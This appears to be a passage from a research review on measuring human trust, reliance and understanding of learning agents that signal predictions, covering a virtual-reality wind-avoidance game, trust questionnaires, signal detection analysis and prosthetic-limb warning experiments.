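| Never leave the sunbeam | 0 | 100 |
| Shelter from every gust | 33 | 50 |
| Shelter from every second gust | 50 | 50 |

Without a partner, the learner found the best habit, which was to stay in the sunbeam. The oracle's warnings were still correct, but the learner had no reason to act on them. Pilarski and colleagues found the lower score with the oracle somewhat surprising, since the warnings should make the problem simpler. They attribute it to the learner having to learn to ignore the warning bit, which they expect to be harder and slower than learning without it.

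Someone who understood the rules could lose nothing from a free warning, because they could ignore it. The control learner cannot ignore the bit at first, because its table treats "bit on" and "bit off" as different situations even when everything else is the same. It has to learn separately in each situation that staying put is best.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The scores come from the last 1,000 episodes of each run, after four million steps of practice, so a delay alone would have to be very long to explain them. The learner may instead have settled into sheltering, which earns a steady reward, and rarely tried the eight uninterrupted steps in the sun needed to discover a better strategy. Longer runs could help distinguish a delay from a lasting failure to find that strategy, but the paper reports none. The researchers returned to a capacity of 6 when they compared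 control algorithms.

### What carries over to people

Researchers who study explanations of AI models also use machines as stand-ins for people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a model on the information that study participants would receive, such as a case and an explanation of how an AI system handled it. They then test whether the model can answer the question participants would be asked, such as what the AI system will predict. If the model answers well on new cases, the information must contain something that helps answer the question. In the three tasks they examined, when the model did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar difference.

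Chen and colleagues intend their method to screen designs before a study with people, not to replace the study. The simulated participants have no cognitive biases, and Chen and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy and that small differences in simulation may not carry over to people. The differences between most of the clocks in the simulated clearing were small enough for this warning to apply. The one person who played the virtual-reality version got on better with the tile-coded trace, although the simulations had slightly favoured the bit cascade.

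A large difference in a simulation may not appear with people if it depends on a limitation they do not have. The control learner scored nothing without a partner because it could not keep track of time or remember which way it was walking, and a person can do both. The simulation therefore shows that one learned bit can supply the missing information, and that the prediction behind it can be learned within a few hundred steps, but not how much the bit would help someone who can already keep track of time.

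It is also debatable whether the simulation contains two partners, since Pilarski and colleagues point out that their two machines could equally be parts of a single one. *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (2021) describes a similar task for a single machine, which tends a field through droughts and monsoons. The machine earns a reward for watering in a drought or for leaving the field alone in a monsoon, but it cannot observe the season. It can solve the problem by learning to predict how long it will be until watering produces a particular result, and using that prediction to decide what to do. The prediction supplies missing information, as the bit does in the clearing, but the machine has no partner to understand or trust.

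The control learner succeeds with the bias unit, so its score is little evidence of understanding. It can adapt to an inverted signal because it has no prior expectation of what the signal means. People told that a vibration means "wind soon" would first have to notice that this was wrong. The learner also has no attitude towards its partner that could differ from its behaviour, so there is no trust to measure apart from its reliance on the bit.

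## How understanding and trust are measured

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, reliance by recording what people do, and understanding by testing what people know about the agent. They measure these separately because the same action can have different causes. A player who leaves the sunbeam when the controller vibrates may trust the agent, may be being cautious, or may have counted the seconds and already planned to leave. Most of these methods come from research on automation and robots whose behavior changes little during a session, so they do not always suit an agent that learns during use.

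### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built what became the most widely used trust questionnaire by grouping words that people associate with trust in machines. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable".

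Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so a researcher reverses the ratings of the five distrust statements, turning a 2 into a 6, and averages all 12 ratings. Suppose one player finds the vibration useful but stays on guard, and averages 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements. Another has no strong opinion and averages 4 on trust and 2.2 on distrust. Both players get an overall score of 4.75.

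Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. A single trust score fitted the ratings poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two groups of statements, but notes that the negative ones may group together only because of their wording. It defends using the overall average because the 12 ratings are strongly correlated. Neither study settles whether distrust is a separate attitude, but researchers lose nothing by reporting separate averages for trust and distrust.

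The scale has other weaknesses. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that it skews answers towards the positive end. An average slightly above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust an agent, although a comparison between two agents may still be informative. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, describe the original statistical analysis as non-standard and suspect that the scale's groups of words reflect trust between people. Researchers also often reword the statements to suit their system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, and note that researchers rarely check whether the new version still works. Some statements are hard to adapt. For example, it is not obvious what "The system has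 integrity" would mean for a vibrating controller.

Studies of joint tasks often use questionnaires by the roboticist Guy Hoffman, which cover trust, the robot's contribution to the team, and fluency, meaning how well the partners coordinate the timing of their actions. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) lists eight statements, including "the human-robot team worked fluently together" and "the robot was committed to the success of the team". The scale meets 6 of the database's 13 quality criteria. Among other problems, the reviewers found that the final statements do not capture fluency as Hoffman defines it. One of the eight is "the robot was untrustworthy", so fluency and trust scores may correlate partly because both include a question about trust.

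Hoffman's paper *Evaluating fluency* also covers objective measures, such as how long the person stands idle and how long one partner waits after the other finishes. Ratings may disagree with these timings. In an online experiment from *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, people watched videos with different timings of human and robot actions, and most of the fluency ratings did not differ between the timings. The ratings may be insensitive to timing, or people may have to do the task themselves to notice a delay.

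Other questionnaires mix trust with understanding. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports an Overcooked study in which 119 participants played with learned agents that did not display predictions. One of its trust statements was "My teammate's actions were reliable and predictable." A player who knows that an agent always misses the first two gusts would find it predictable but not reliable, and would have no clear way to answer.

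### When to ask about trust

In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), 60 people played 50 short games of Overcooked with a scripted agent, which showed its intentions to half of them. They rated 23 statements based on Hoffman's scales once, after the last game. Ratings collected this way can show that one group ended up trusting the agent more than the other, but not whether trust grew steadily, fell and recovered, or stayed the same throughout.

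The timing of trust ratings matters more when the agent is learning. A player might give the same final rating to an agent that warned well from the beginning and to one that failed to warn of the first five gusts but then improved. The final rating would not show whether the player trusted the second agent too much at first, or how long they kept ignoring it after it became reliable.

Researchers could measure trust more often with a shorter questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* proposes a version with three statements, about confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. In two studies, with 182 and 180 participants, people gave higher ratings to a system described as performing well or acting fairly. The short version predicted their intention to follow the system's advice about as well as the full one. However, the participants only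 read descriptions of the system, and people do not always do what they intend. All three statements are positive, so the short version cannot measure distrust separately from trust.

Asking even three questions interrupts a task that depends on timing. If a researcher pauses the winter clearing task, the player loses count of the seconds and has to rely more on the agent afterwards. Asking between trials avoids this, but Brenneis and colleagues reset their agent before every trial, so the most important changes in trust would happen during the trial, before the researcher asked about them.

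### Reliance and calibration

Researchers can measure behaviour at every signal without interrupting anyone. The simplest measure is how often a person follows the signal. A finer one is the time between the signal and the person's response, such as the player leaving the sunbeam. A high rate of following shows strong reliance, but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

Suppose an agent gives 20 signals, 14 right and 6 wrong, and Ana and Ben each decide whether to follow each one.

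| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right signals followed, of 14 | 12 (86%) | 12 (86%) |
| Wrong signals followed, of 6 | 5 (83%) | 1 (17%) |
| All signals followed, of 20 | 17 (85%) | 13 (65%) |
| Correct decisions, of 20 | 13 (65%) | 17 (85%) |

Ana relies on the agent more, but only Ben distinguishes right signals from wrong ones. Ana would have made 14 correct decisions by following every signal, one more than she made using her own judgement. The overall rate of following doesn't measure how well someone tells right signals from wrong ones. Someone who followed 14 signals chosen at random would have a following rate equal to the agent's 70% accuracy and still not know which signals to believe.

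Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell signals apart from the general willingness to follow them. The ability is

$$d' = z(\text{share of right signals followed}) - z(\text{share of wrong signals followed})$$

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. Ana's d′ is 1.07 − 0.97, or about 0.1, which is close to guessing. Ben's is 1.07 + 0.97, or about 2.0.

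These figures would be uncertain in a real experiment. With only six wrong signals, the share that people follow changes by 17 percentage points if one decision changes. Researchers need many errors to estimate this share well, but people may respond differently to an agent that makes many errors than to one that makes few.

The table also doesn't show when the agent made its errors. If most came early, Ben could have earned his score by ignoring the agent at first and following it later. If they were spread evenly, he must have had some other information about each signal, such as his own count of the seconds. A study of a learning agent therefore has to report the order of decisions as well as the totals.

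Periods when the agent gives no signal also need to be scored. A player who stays in the sun because the controller isn't vibrating is relying on the agent just as much as one who leaves when it vibrates. Human-factors researchers often call acting on an alarm "compliance" and reserve "reliance" for carrying on when there is no alarm. An untrained accumulation agent gives no signals, so a table that includes only signals would omit every error it makes in the first few gusts.

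Delegation is another measure of reliance. Le Guillou and colleagues cite experiments by Muir in which operators who trusted an automated system more took back manual control less often. In their own study, they used participants' ratings of the agent's contribution as an indirect measure of willingness to hand over control. They also counted useful actions, such as fetching ingredients and delivering dishes, to calculate the agent's share of the work. The explanations affected the ratings more than the counts, so perceived and actual delegation can differ. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest asking participants to estimate the agent's contribution as a percentage, which researchers could compare directly with the measured share. A high measured share doesn't necessarily indicate trust, because a slow player leaves more work to the agent whether or not they trust it.

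### A second task that requires trust

Players can watch the heat gauge, count the seconds and feel for the vibration at once, so their movements do not show which of these they depend on. Brenneis and colleagues propose giving players an optional second task that is mentally demanding while they collect heat. To concentrate on it, players would have to stop counting and leave the timing of the wind to the agent. The more they engaged in the second task, the more they would appear to trust the agent. Brenneis and colleagues did not test this idea.

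Suppose the second task is adding up numbers, and each correct sum earns a small reward. A player who does not trust the agent might complete one sum before each gust and spend the rest of the time counting. After several good warnings, the same player might complete six. If one warning then fails and the number drops to two, the researcher sees the loss of trust within seconds. In a five-minute trial with gusts every 20 seconds, this method would give about 15 readings, compared with one from a questionnaire at the end.

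The task has to be voluntary, because players who must do the sums may rely on the agent only because they have no attention to spare. Even when the sums are optional, players may do more of them because they enjoy arithmetic, are tired of standing in the sun, or care little about losing heat. Some people can also count and add at the same time. These differences would affect comparisons between players more than comparisons of the same player across conditions.

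A trial without an agent would show how many sums each player attempts without help keeping time. The increase with an agent would be a better measure than the total number of sums. Brenneis and colleagues also recommend a comparison with an agent that has finished learning. If players gradually do more sums with that agent too, at least part of the increase comes from their growing familiarity with the task rather than from the agent's improvement.

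Engagement in the second task measures reliance as defined here, and trust is one explanation for that reliance. A short trust questionnaire after each trial could help test this explanation, as could varying the penalty for being hit by the wind. Players who do as many sums when the penalty is high as when it is low are either confident in the agent or indifferent to the game.

Risk-taking has a similar problem as a measure of trust. A player who, after a warning, stays in the sun to finish filling the gauge may seem to trust the agent's timing. But the player has time to do this only if the warning comes early enough, such as three seconds ahead rather than one. Brenneis and colleagues therefore caution that such behaviour may not be a fair indicator of trust when comparing agents with different lead times.

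### Workload

A signal may be worth having even if the score stays the same, because the person can reach that score with less effort. Researchers usually measure this workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the Overcooked study with 119 participants, people rated all of these except physical demand on a seven-point scale after each four-minute game. Typical questions were "How mentally demanding was the task?" and "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?"

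In that survey, a high number meant a heavy load on every question except the one about success, where it meant that the person had done well. A researcher has to reverse that answer before averaging, or doing well will raise a player's load score.

A low workload score can also have different causes. Players report less effort when they stop counting because the agent counts reliably, but also when they give up on avoiding the wind. Game scores can distinguish these two cases. It is harder to recognise players who have stopped checking an agent that still makes occasional mistakes, because their effort is low and their game score stays high until the next mistake. A second task further complicates the comparison because the work it adds may cancel out the effort the agent saves.

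### Testing what people understand

The most direct test of understanding is to ask people what the agent will do next and compare their answers with what it does. The test needs a baseline, because if an agent vibrates during one second in ten, a person who always answers "no vibration" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the agent.

Prediction agents also make understanding harder to measure, because a person may foresee the signal by foreseeing the event. Someone who has counted 18 seconds since the last regular gust can expect both the wind and the vibration without knowing anything about how the agent works. The informative cases are those where the agent is about to make a mistake. A player who says "the wind will come now, but the agent won't warn me, because it has only felt one gust" understands both the agent and the wind pattern.

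Researchers can also stop the task and ask questions about it. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for aircraft simulators. The researcher freezes the simulation at unannounced moments, blanks the screens, asks about the current situation, and scores the answers against the simulator's records. Situation awareness has three parts: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the clearing, suitable questions might be:

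- Was the right-hand controller vibrating when the game stopped?
- What did that tell you about the wind?
- Would the wind have reached you within the next two seconds?

Researchers can mark SAGAT answers right or wrong, and players cannot look up the answers while the screen is blank. However, each freeze interrupts the player's counting, as a trust questionnaire in the middle of a trial does. The questions can also draw attention to something the player had been ignoring, such as the difference between the two controllers, and so improve the understanding they are supposed to measure. One remedy is to freeze only some trials and measure performance in the others.

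Finally, researchers can ask people to describe the agent's strategy in their own words. Their answers can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to test, such as that the agent can see the heat gauge. But people vary in how much they say, a fluent explanation may be wrong, and somebody has to decide how to classify the answers.

### What observers infer from watching an agent learn

In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) used open questions to study what people infer about a reinforcement-learning agent that is still learning. Participants only watched videos. They did not work on a task with the agent, and it did not signal any predictions to them.

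In their first experiment, Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine people, five of whom were students with some knowledge of reinforcement learning. The participants watched a Q-learning agent learn to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The interviewers asked them to think aloud and to imagine that they were teaching the agent, although they could not intervene. The interviewers also asked why the agent acted as it did and what was going on in its "brain". Some participants saw two full-length videos, and others saw the same material in six shorter clips. Those who watched the clips made about three times as many statements.

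The interviews produced 264 statements. Hilpert and colleagues grouped 127 of them, or 48%, into four themes:

- **Goals** (23 statements): what the agent is trying to achieve.
- **Knowledge** (36): what it knows or remembers about the task and its surroundings.
- **Decision making** (50): how it chooses its actions.
- **Learning mechanisms** (18): how experience changes it.

The remaining statements included descriptions of the scene, general remarks about progress, and inferences about the agent's feelings or eyesight.

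For the second experiment, Hilpert and colleagues recruited 35 people online and excluded one for inattentive answers. To make the agents seem less human, they replaced the elf on the ice with two service robots. One was a cleaning robot that used Q-learning to find patches of dirt and reach the exit without breaking vases. The other was a robot arm that learned to push a box of medication to a target on a table. It used deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method with neural networks that suits continuous movements. Each participant watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its learning.

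After every clip, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, as a percentage. They rated how relevant each of the four themes was, and answered an open question about each one. With 34 people, six clips and four themes, this gave 816 answers, which Hilpert and colleagues split into 1,105 statements. (An extended abstract by Hilpert and colleagues instead gives 832 statements for the 43 participants in both experiments.) Within each theme, most statements fell into four groups:

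| Theme | Groups of statements, with number of mentions |
|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving the task (276), doing it efficiently or safely (55), learning about the surroundings (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | The surroundings (89), what the task requires (86), how to do it (78), lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decision making | Based on expected outcomes (90), based on experience (65), random or exploratory (49), no decisions (28) |
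| Learning mechanisms | From feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

Participants rated all four themes as relevant, with average ratings significantly above neutral at every stage of learning, and the ratings tended to rise in the later clips. These ratings are weaker support for the themes than they may seem, because the researchers named each theme and asked about it after every clip, with questions such as "What goals do you think the robot has?" Someone who had not thought of the robot as having goals would probably still have suggested one. The briefing also explained the robots' objectives and rewards, which may partly account for the 276 statements about achieving the task.

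On average, participants' estimates of how much the robots had learned closely followed the robots' actual progress, measured by the rewards the robots had collected. Early on, participants thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, but later they rated the robot arm's progress more highly. The robots' actual progress showed much the same pattern. If participants had merely assumed that every learner improves with time, they would have had no reason to reverse their ranking.

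Hilpert and colleagues did not score participants' answers about how the robots learned against the algorithms, so it is unknown how accurate the answers were. Many were broadly right, since they described learning from feedback or by exploring, which are both central to reinforcement learning. But participants had just read an introduction to the subject, so some may have been repeating it.

Other answers were clearly mistaken. In the first experiment, one person thought that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. In the second, someone suggested that the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants and learned where the obstacles were in each. A Q-learning agent with only a table of action values cannot divide a room into regions. Hilpert and colleagues warn that such human-like explanations may credit an agent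 with more deliberate strategy than it has.

The classification is also somewhat uncertain because Hilpert and colleagues repeated the sorting several times but did not report how often independent coders agreed. They recommend that future studies check this.

The results suggest that people can judge an agent's progress without knowing how it learns. A good estimate of progress may be enough for calibrated trust while the agent improves steadily. But a player with only that estimate would not know that a late gust could fall in time bins where the agent has learned nothing. The robots in the videos were also easier to judge than an agent that only vibrates, because observers could see every broken vase and misplaced box. A player in the clearing can compare a warning with the wind only about once every 20 seconds.

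## Case studies with artificial limbs and a foraging game

People who reach for a table know roughly when their hand will touch it, because the brain predicts what each movement will feel like. Someone with a powered artificial arm has much less information. The arm's motors measure their own position, speed and electrical load, but commercial limbs rarely give the wearer any feedback, according to *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024), a University of Alberta doctoral dissertation. The wearer has to watch the arm, but can't see how hard a motor is straining. A vibration that starts when the motor strains comes too late to prevent the strain, but a learned prediction can start it a moment earlier. This made artificial limbs an obvious early test of shared predictions.

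All the limb experiments described here took place in laboratories with participants who had no amputation. No limb in ordinary use appears to send learned predictions to its wearer, though some limbs worn at home use machine learning for control. *Adaptive EMG Pattern Recognition Reduces Frequency and Improves Quality*, by Wright and Lock of Coapt, a company in this field, describes limbs that identify the wearer's intended movement from patterns of muscle activity. A warning, by contrast, has to help the wearer interpret the device.

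### Vibration before a collision

Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb*, compared a predictive warning with an ordinary one. Their experiment expanded on the preliminary work in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*. Five people used a thumb joystick to swing a robot arm from side to side at a fixed speed inside a box 27 cm wide. The arm was attached to a mannequin, and the participants wore a sleeve with a small vibration motor over the shoulder. They had to bring the arm close to each wall without hitting it hard. Everyone did four five-minute tasks in the same order:

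| Task | Sight and hearing | The sleeve vibrates when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Normal | The load exceeds 650 |
| 2. No feedback | Blindfold and music | Never |
| 3. Reactive feedback | Blindfold and music | The load exceeds 420 |
| 4. Predictive feedback | Blindfold and music | The predicted load exceeds 900 |

The load is a reading from the motor, with a maximum of 1,024. During training, participants deliberately pushed the arm against the walls so the agent could learn where the load rose. The agent learned a GVF with the load as its cumulant and a discount of 0.92, which gives a horizon of about 0.6 seconds. It kept separate estimates for 32 positions of the shoulder joint, and for whether the arm was moving clockwise, moving anticlockwise or standing still. The researchers chose the discount, the positions and both thresholds by hand, and switched off learning after the first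 task.

Average load was significantly lower with predictive feedback than with reactive feedback (p = 0.038) or no feedback (p = 0.031). Load did not differ significantly between reactive feedback and no feedback. The reported F statistic, 16.4 with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, implies that feedback type accounted for about 80% of the variation in load left after removing differences between people. This is a very large effect, but five people are too few to estimate its size well.

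With reactive feedback, participants pushed the arm into both walls until it visibly bent. With predictive feedback, they still approached both walls but usually stopped at a light touch, so they did not lower the load simply by staying away from the walls. The arm also spent more of its time in the middle of the box.

The order of the tasks weakens the result, because participants had practised most by the time they received predictive feedback. Practice alone does not explain the result very convincingly, since the load did not fall significantly between the second and third tasks. However, a study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. Giving half the participants the two kinds of feedback in the opposite order would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of prediction.

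The predictive vibration was more sensitive as well as earlier. The reactive threshold had to be above the electrical noise from normal movement. Learning averages this noise out, so the researchers could set the prediction's threshold at 23% of its highest recorded value, compared with 51% for the reactive signal. With a discount of 0.92, a steady load of only 72 would bring a perfect prediction to 900. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from warning of gentler contact, which a reactive signal might also have detected if its noise had been filtered out.

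Once learning stopped, the agent was in effect a table with one number for each position and direction. A programmer could have measured the box and set up much the same warning zones near the walls. Learning made that measurement unnecessary, but the experiment did not compare learned warnings with programmed ones, so it is better evidence for warning people early than for having an agent learn when to warn them.

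Parker and colleagues did not measure trust or test what participants understood. They expected more communication from the limb to make its control options "more trustworthy", and left testing this to later studies. They also suggested that participants needed little training to understand the signal because they had already learned from vibrating phones to treat vibration as a prompt to act.

### Vibration before the arm switches joints

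A prediction can also prepare the user for what the arm is about to do. Modern powered arms can have more than 20 grips and joint movements, but the user often controls only one at a time and has to step through a list to switch to another. In *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch*, Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016) built a five-joint arm that learned to make some of these switches itself. It also used an earlier method that puts the joint the user most likely wants at the top of the list.

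To decide when to switch, the arm learned to predict whether the user would accept a switch made at that moment. The cumulant was 1 if the user finished switching by moving a different joint, and 0 if they went back to the original one. The discount was 1 while switching was in progress and 0 otherwise. With these settings, a perfectly learned GVF equals the probability that the user wants a different joint. The arm switched when its estimate exceeded 0.3, a threshold Edwards and colleagues chose by trial and error and then kept fixed.

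In the first experiment, an experienced operator repeated a simple movement, and the arm started switching by itself after four visits to the same position. When the task changed so that one switch was no longer needed, the operator had to reverse it three times before the arm stopped making it. An agent that learns this quickly is easy to correct, but its user has to keep track of what it currently predicts.

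The second experiment tested whether a signal would help with this. Another person controlled the arm with muscle signals, moving the shoulder from side to side and opening the gripper at one end and closing it at the other. He tried four methods in three-minute runs, repeating each method four times:

- a fixed list of joints;
- a list that the arm reordered;
- a reordered list with automatic switching;
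- the same automatic switching with vibration on the forearm.

The vibration's frequency rose in proportion to the prediction, so the participant could feel a switch becoming more likely. He also heard a sound whenever the joint changed.

Without the vibration, he made more errors, often because he wasn't sure whether the arm was about to switch. In the run that Edwards and colleagues present as typical, the arm switched by itself once without vibration and 12 times with it. Vibration also reduced the number of manual switches, although the total time spent switching was about the same as with the reordered list alone. Edwards and colleagues call the reduction in manual switches significant but report no statistical test.

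Part of this difference may have arisen because the vibration improved the arm's learning as well as the participant's decisions, though this is hard to confirm with one participant. The arm could switch joints only while it was still and the user had not yet started switching. A user who doesn't know what the arm is about to do may switch first, or switch at the same moment and overshoot the joint he wants. Going back to the original joint then lowers the arm's prediction. If he feels the vibration rising, he can wait and accept the switch, which raises the prediction for next time.

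The only evidence about understanding comes from the participant's comments. He said that once the arm switched consistently, he needed the vibration less because he could accurately anticipate what the arm would do. Edwards and colleagues did not test this by asking him to predict the next switch, and they did not measure trust. His comment suggests that a signal may be most useful while the person and the agent are still learning about each other, and that it could later stop helping the user even if it remains just as accurate.

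### Warnings from a hand that is still learning

The wall experiment avoided the problem of changing reliability by freezing the agent's learning. Parker's dissertation includes two later limb experiments in which the agent kept learning during use. In the first, the one-participant study of forgotten walls described earlier, even when the agent looked four positions ahead, the participant touched a wall late in one of three trials. Each trial had 50 back-and-forth movements.

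The second experiment had 16 participants, none of whom had used muscle signals to control a device before. They wore a brace that held a robot hand next to their own, and they opened and closed the robot hand by tensing their forearm muscles. They had to carry flexible plastic cups across a table without crushing them. The cups came in three stiffnesses, and each participant moved each cup 30 times without warnings, then 30 times with them. A sound marked a crush when the load on the hand's motor reached about three-quarters of its range, and the warning threshold was at about half.

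Eight participants received a direct warning, which sounded when the measured load crossed the threshold. For the other eight, the warning sounded when a learned prediction of the load crossed the same threshold. The hand made this prediction from its position, speed and load. It had to learn from scratch while the participant used it, so the first few crushes came without a warning. To give the hand examples to learn from, the researchers asked participants in both groups to crush the cup on purpose in one move out of five.

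Direct warnings reduced crushes much more than learned ones. Parker describes the learned warnings as no better than no warning, although the hand usually learned to give them quickly. He calls the difference between the groups large, but the statistical tests he lists cover gaze and timing, not crushes. Participants with direct warnings also moved the cups faster.

Parker had expected the learned warnings to do nearly as well, because earlier notice of a crush would make up for the ones the agent missed at the start. But he writes that the predictions, as he set them up, gave participants no information about timing that the direct warnings lacked. The agent therefore needed time to learn, but its warnings lacked the main advantage of a prediction. The experiment shows the harm a learning period can do, but it is a poor test of whether predictions with a useful lead time would prevent crushes.

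Parker interviewed each participant for about ten minutes after each condition. He had expected people to become suspicious when the hand failed to give the promised warnings. Participants noticed the early failures, but they usually moved past them and described the warnings as improving. One said that the first cup "took a bit to get dialled in" and that the second seemed consistent. This is some evidence that early failures don't permanently damage trust, though the participants knew they were in a short study and risked only a plastic cup.

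The interviews also show why a person's account of a signal needs checking against the records. One participant with direct warnings didn't think they had ever heard a warning without crushing the cup. The records for that condition show 13 warnings and six crushes, so at least seven warnings came without a crush. Most participants in both groups guessed that their warnings were learned. Those with direct warnings said they guessed this because the sounds seemed inconsistent, and one of them crushed several cups on purpose to find out whether the warning was changing. The threshold for direct warnings was fixed, but a fixed threshold can evidently seem to change when someone cannot control their grip precisely.

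Some participants tried to stop closing the hand before the warning sounded, and treated the sound as a sign that they had already squeezed too hard rather than as a signal to stop. Parker thinks this supports the idea that people use feedback to build their own internal prediction of how the hand behaves. If so, counting how often people stopped after a warning wouldn't measure everything they had learned from the warnings.

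Parker inferred confidence from interviews and eye movements rather than a trust questionnaire. In most comparisons, people with learned warnings looked at the cup earlier before picking it up, and they spent a smaller share of each move grasping and releasing it. He reads this as slightly greater confidence. However, nobody could hear a warning before touching the cup, which he acknowledges makes the early glances hard to explain. He also selected a few of the 62 measures he calculated and compared them separately for each stiffness, so some differences could easily have arisen by chance.

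The dissertation claims to be the first to show that real-time machine learning can learn "something of value to a human user" of an artificial limb. The best support for this is the lower load in the 2019 experiment, where the agent learned during training but not while participants were using its warnings. The two experiments in which learning continued provide weaker support, because one had a single participant and in the other the learned warnings were less effective than a simple threshold on a sensor. Participants found an improving device interesting, which may be valuable in itself, but Parker doubts the novelty would hold their interest for long if the device kept performing poorly.

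### An agent that learns when to give a cue

In all of these limb experiments, the designers fixed the rule that turned a prediction into a signal. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2019), in *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment*, let an agent learn part of that rule too. Their only participant, one of the authors, collected "fruit", shown as coloured balls, on a platform in virtual reality. Six balls stood around the edge, and each changed colour as it ripened. A ball could earn or lose points depending on when the player picked it, and the link between colour and points changed in every three-minute trial. During regular dark periods of about 20 seconds, the player could see the balls' shapes but not their colours, which the agent could still detect.

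The agent learned the value of the fruit only from the player. The player could touch a ball with the right-hand controller to harvest it for points, or with the left-hand controller to give up the points and teach the agent what a ball of that colour was worth. The agent used ordinary supervised learning on these individual examples to predict the points for any colour, so it did not have to predict a discounted sum of future events.

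The player did three trials in each of three conditions. The first condition had no agent. In the second, a fixed rule played a ball's own sound whenever the agent predicted that picking that ball would earn points. In the third, the agent decided whether to play the sound using a contextual bandit, a method that tries different actions in each situation and learns from the reward that follows. The agent became more likely to play a sound at a similar predicted value if the player gained points soon after hearing one, and less likely if the player lost points.

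The third agent could therefore adjust to a slow player. A ball just past its peak may still be worth points when the sound starts but lose the player points by the time they reach it. The bandit could learn to stay silent in such cases, while the fixed rule would keep giving the cue. The bandit could also reduce the number of sounds. If half of all colours were worth points, an agent that had learned them perfectly and followed the fixed rule would signal about three of the six balls at any moment.

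The player collected more fruit in the dark with either agent than without one, but also made many mistakes, especially at night and with balls in less familiar positions. Pilarski and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the player learning what the sounds meant. They also calculated the score without the moves that lost points, and the learned cues then looked promising. But a player loses points by following bad cues or misunderstanding good ones, so this measure leaves out much of what the cues should be judged on.

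The player relied on the agent to collect fruit in the dark, because they had no other way to tell the colours apart. The study did not measure trust or understanding, so it's unclear whether the player's mistakes came from mishearing which fruit a sound referred to, reacting too late, or correctly following a cue based on a wrong prediction. The agent had a similar problem, because if the player picked the wrong fruit after a good cue, the lost points could teach the agent that the cue was bad. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that future agents should take account of the player's hesitation, gaze and head position, which might help to tell these cases apart.

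They also conclude that introducing cues gradually, as the bandit did, is probably better than using a fixed rule from the start. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the bandit always came last, after nine minutes of play with the fixed rule. Nine minutes with each agent also left the player little time to learn the new colours in every trial, teach them to the agent and work out when its sounds were worth following.

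## A case study of one person with an agent that learns during use

After the fruit-picking game, much the same research group studied one person playing in the winter clearing for seven and a half hours, with the conditions in mixed order. Brenneis and colleagues published the work as a pilot study, and Pilarski and colleagues describe it more fully in the Frost Hollow paper. COVID-19 restrictions prevented the group from recruiting outside participants as planned, so the participant was a 40-year-old man from the research team.

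### Ninety trials in the clearing

The study tested the fixed, drift and random wind patterns under three playing conditions. Irregular calms lasted 12 to 22 seconds, and in the drift pattern each differed from the previous one by up to two seconds. The participant played alone, with an agent that used the bit cascade as its clock, or with an agent that used the tile-coded trace, whose later time bins are wider. Each of the ten sessions included one five-minute trial of each of the nine combinations, for a total of 90 trials over about a month. Both agents started every trial with all their estimates at zero.

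To score a point, the participant had to fill the heat gauge and then raise a controller above his head while standing in the sunbeam. The game hid the gauge until it was 90% full, so he had to keep track of his heat as well as the time until the next gust. He could count however he liked, but without a watch or other outside help. He was also told to leave the sunbeam in three measured steps and not to run.

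The participant was an expert who already knew the rules, so his own learning was less likely to hide small differences between the agents. But he also knew exactly how both agents learned, and he might have played differently if he had recognised them. The researchers therefore hid the order of the trials from him and began each fixed or drift trial with a calm period of unpredictable length, between 12 and 20 seconds. He saw none of the recorded data until the analysis was over. One colleague analysed the measurements and another analysed his written notes, and they compared their findings only afterwards.

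This blinding could not be complete. The participant knew at once when he had no agent, so the researchers grouped the three trials without one, alternately at the start and the end of a session. He also had a good clue to the type of agent, because only the tile-coded trace was likely to produce a well-timed vibration before the third gust. If the researchers had asked him to guess the agent after each trial, they could have measured how well the blinding worked.

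### Less time in the wind, but no clear gain in points

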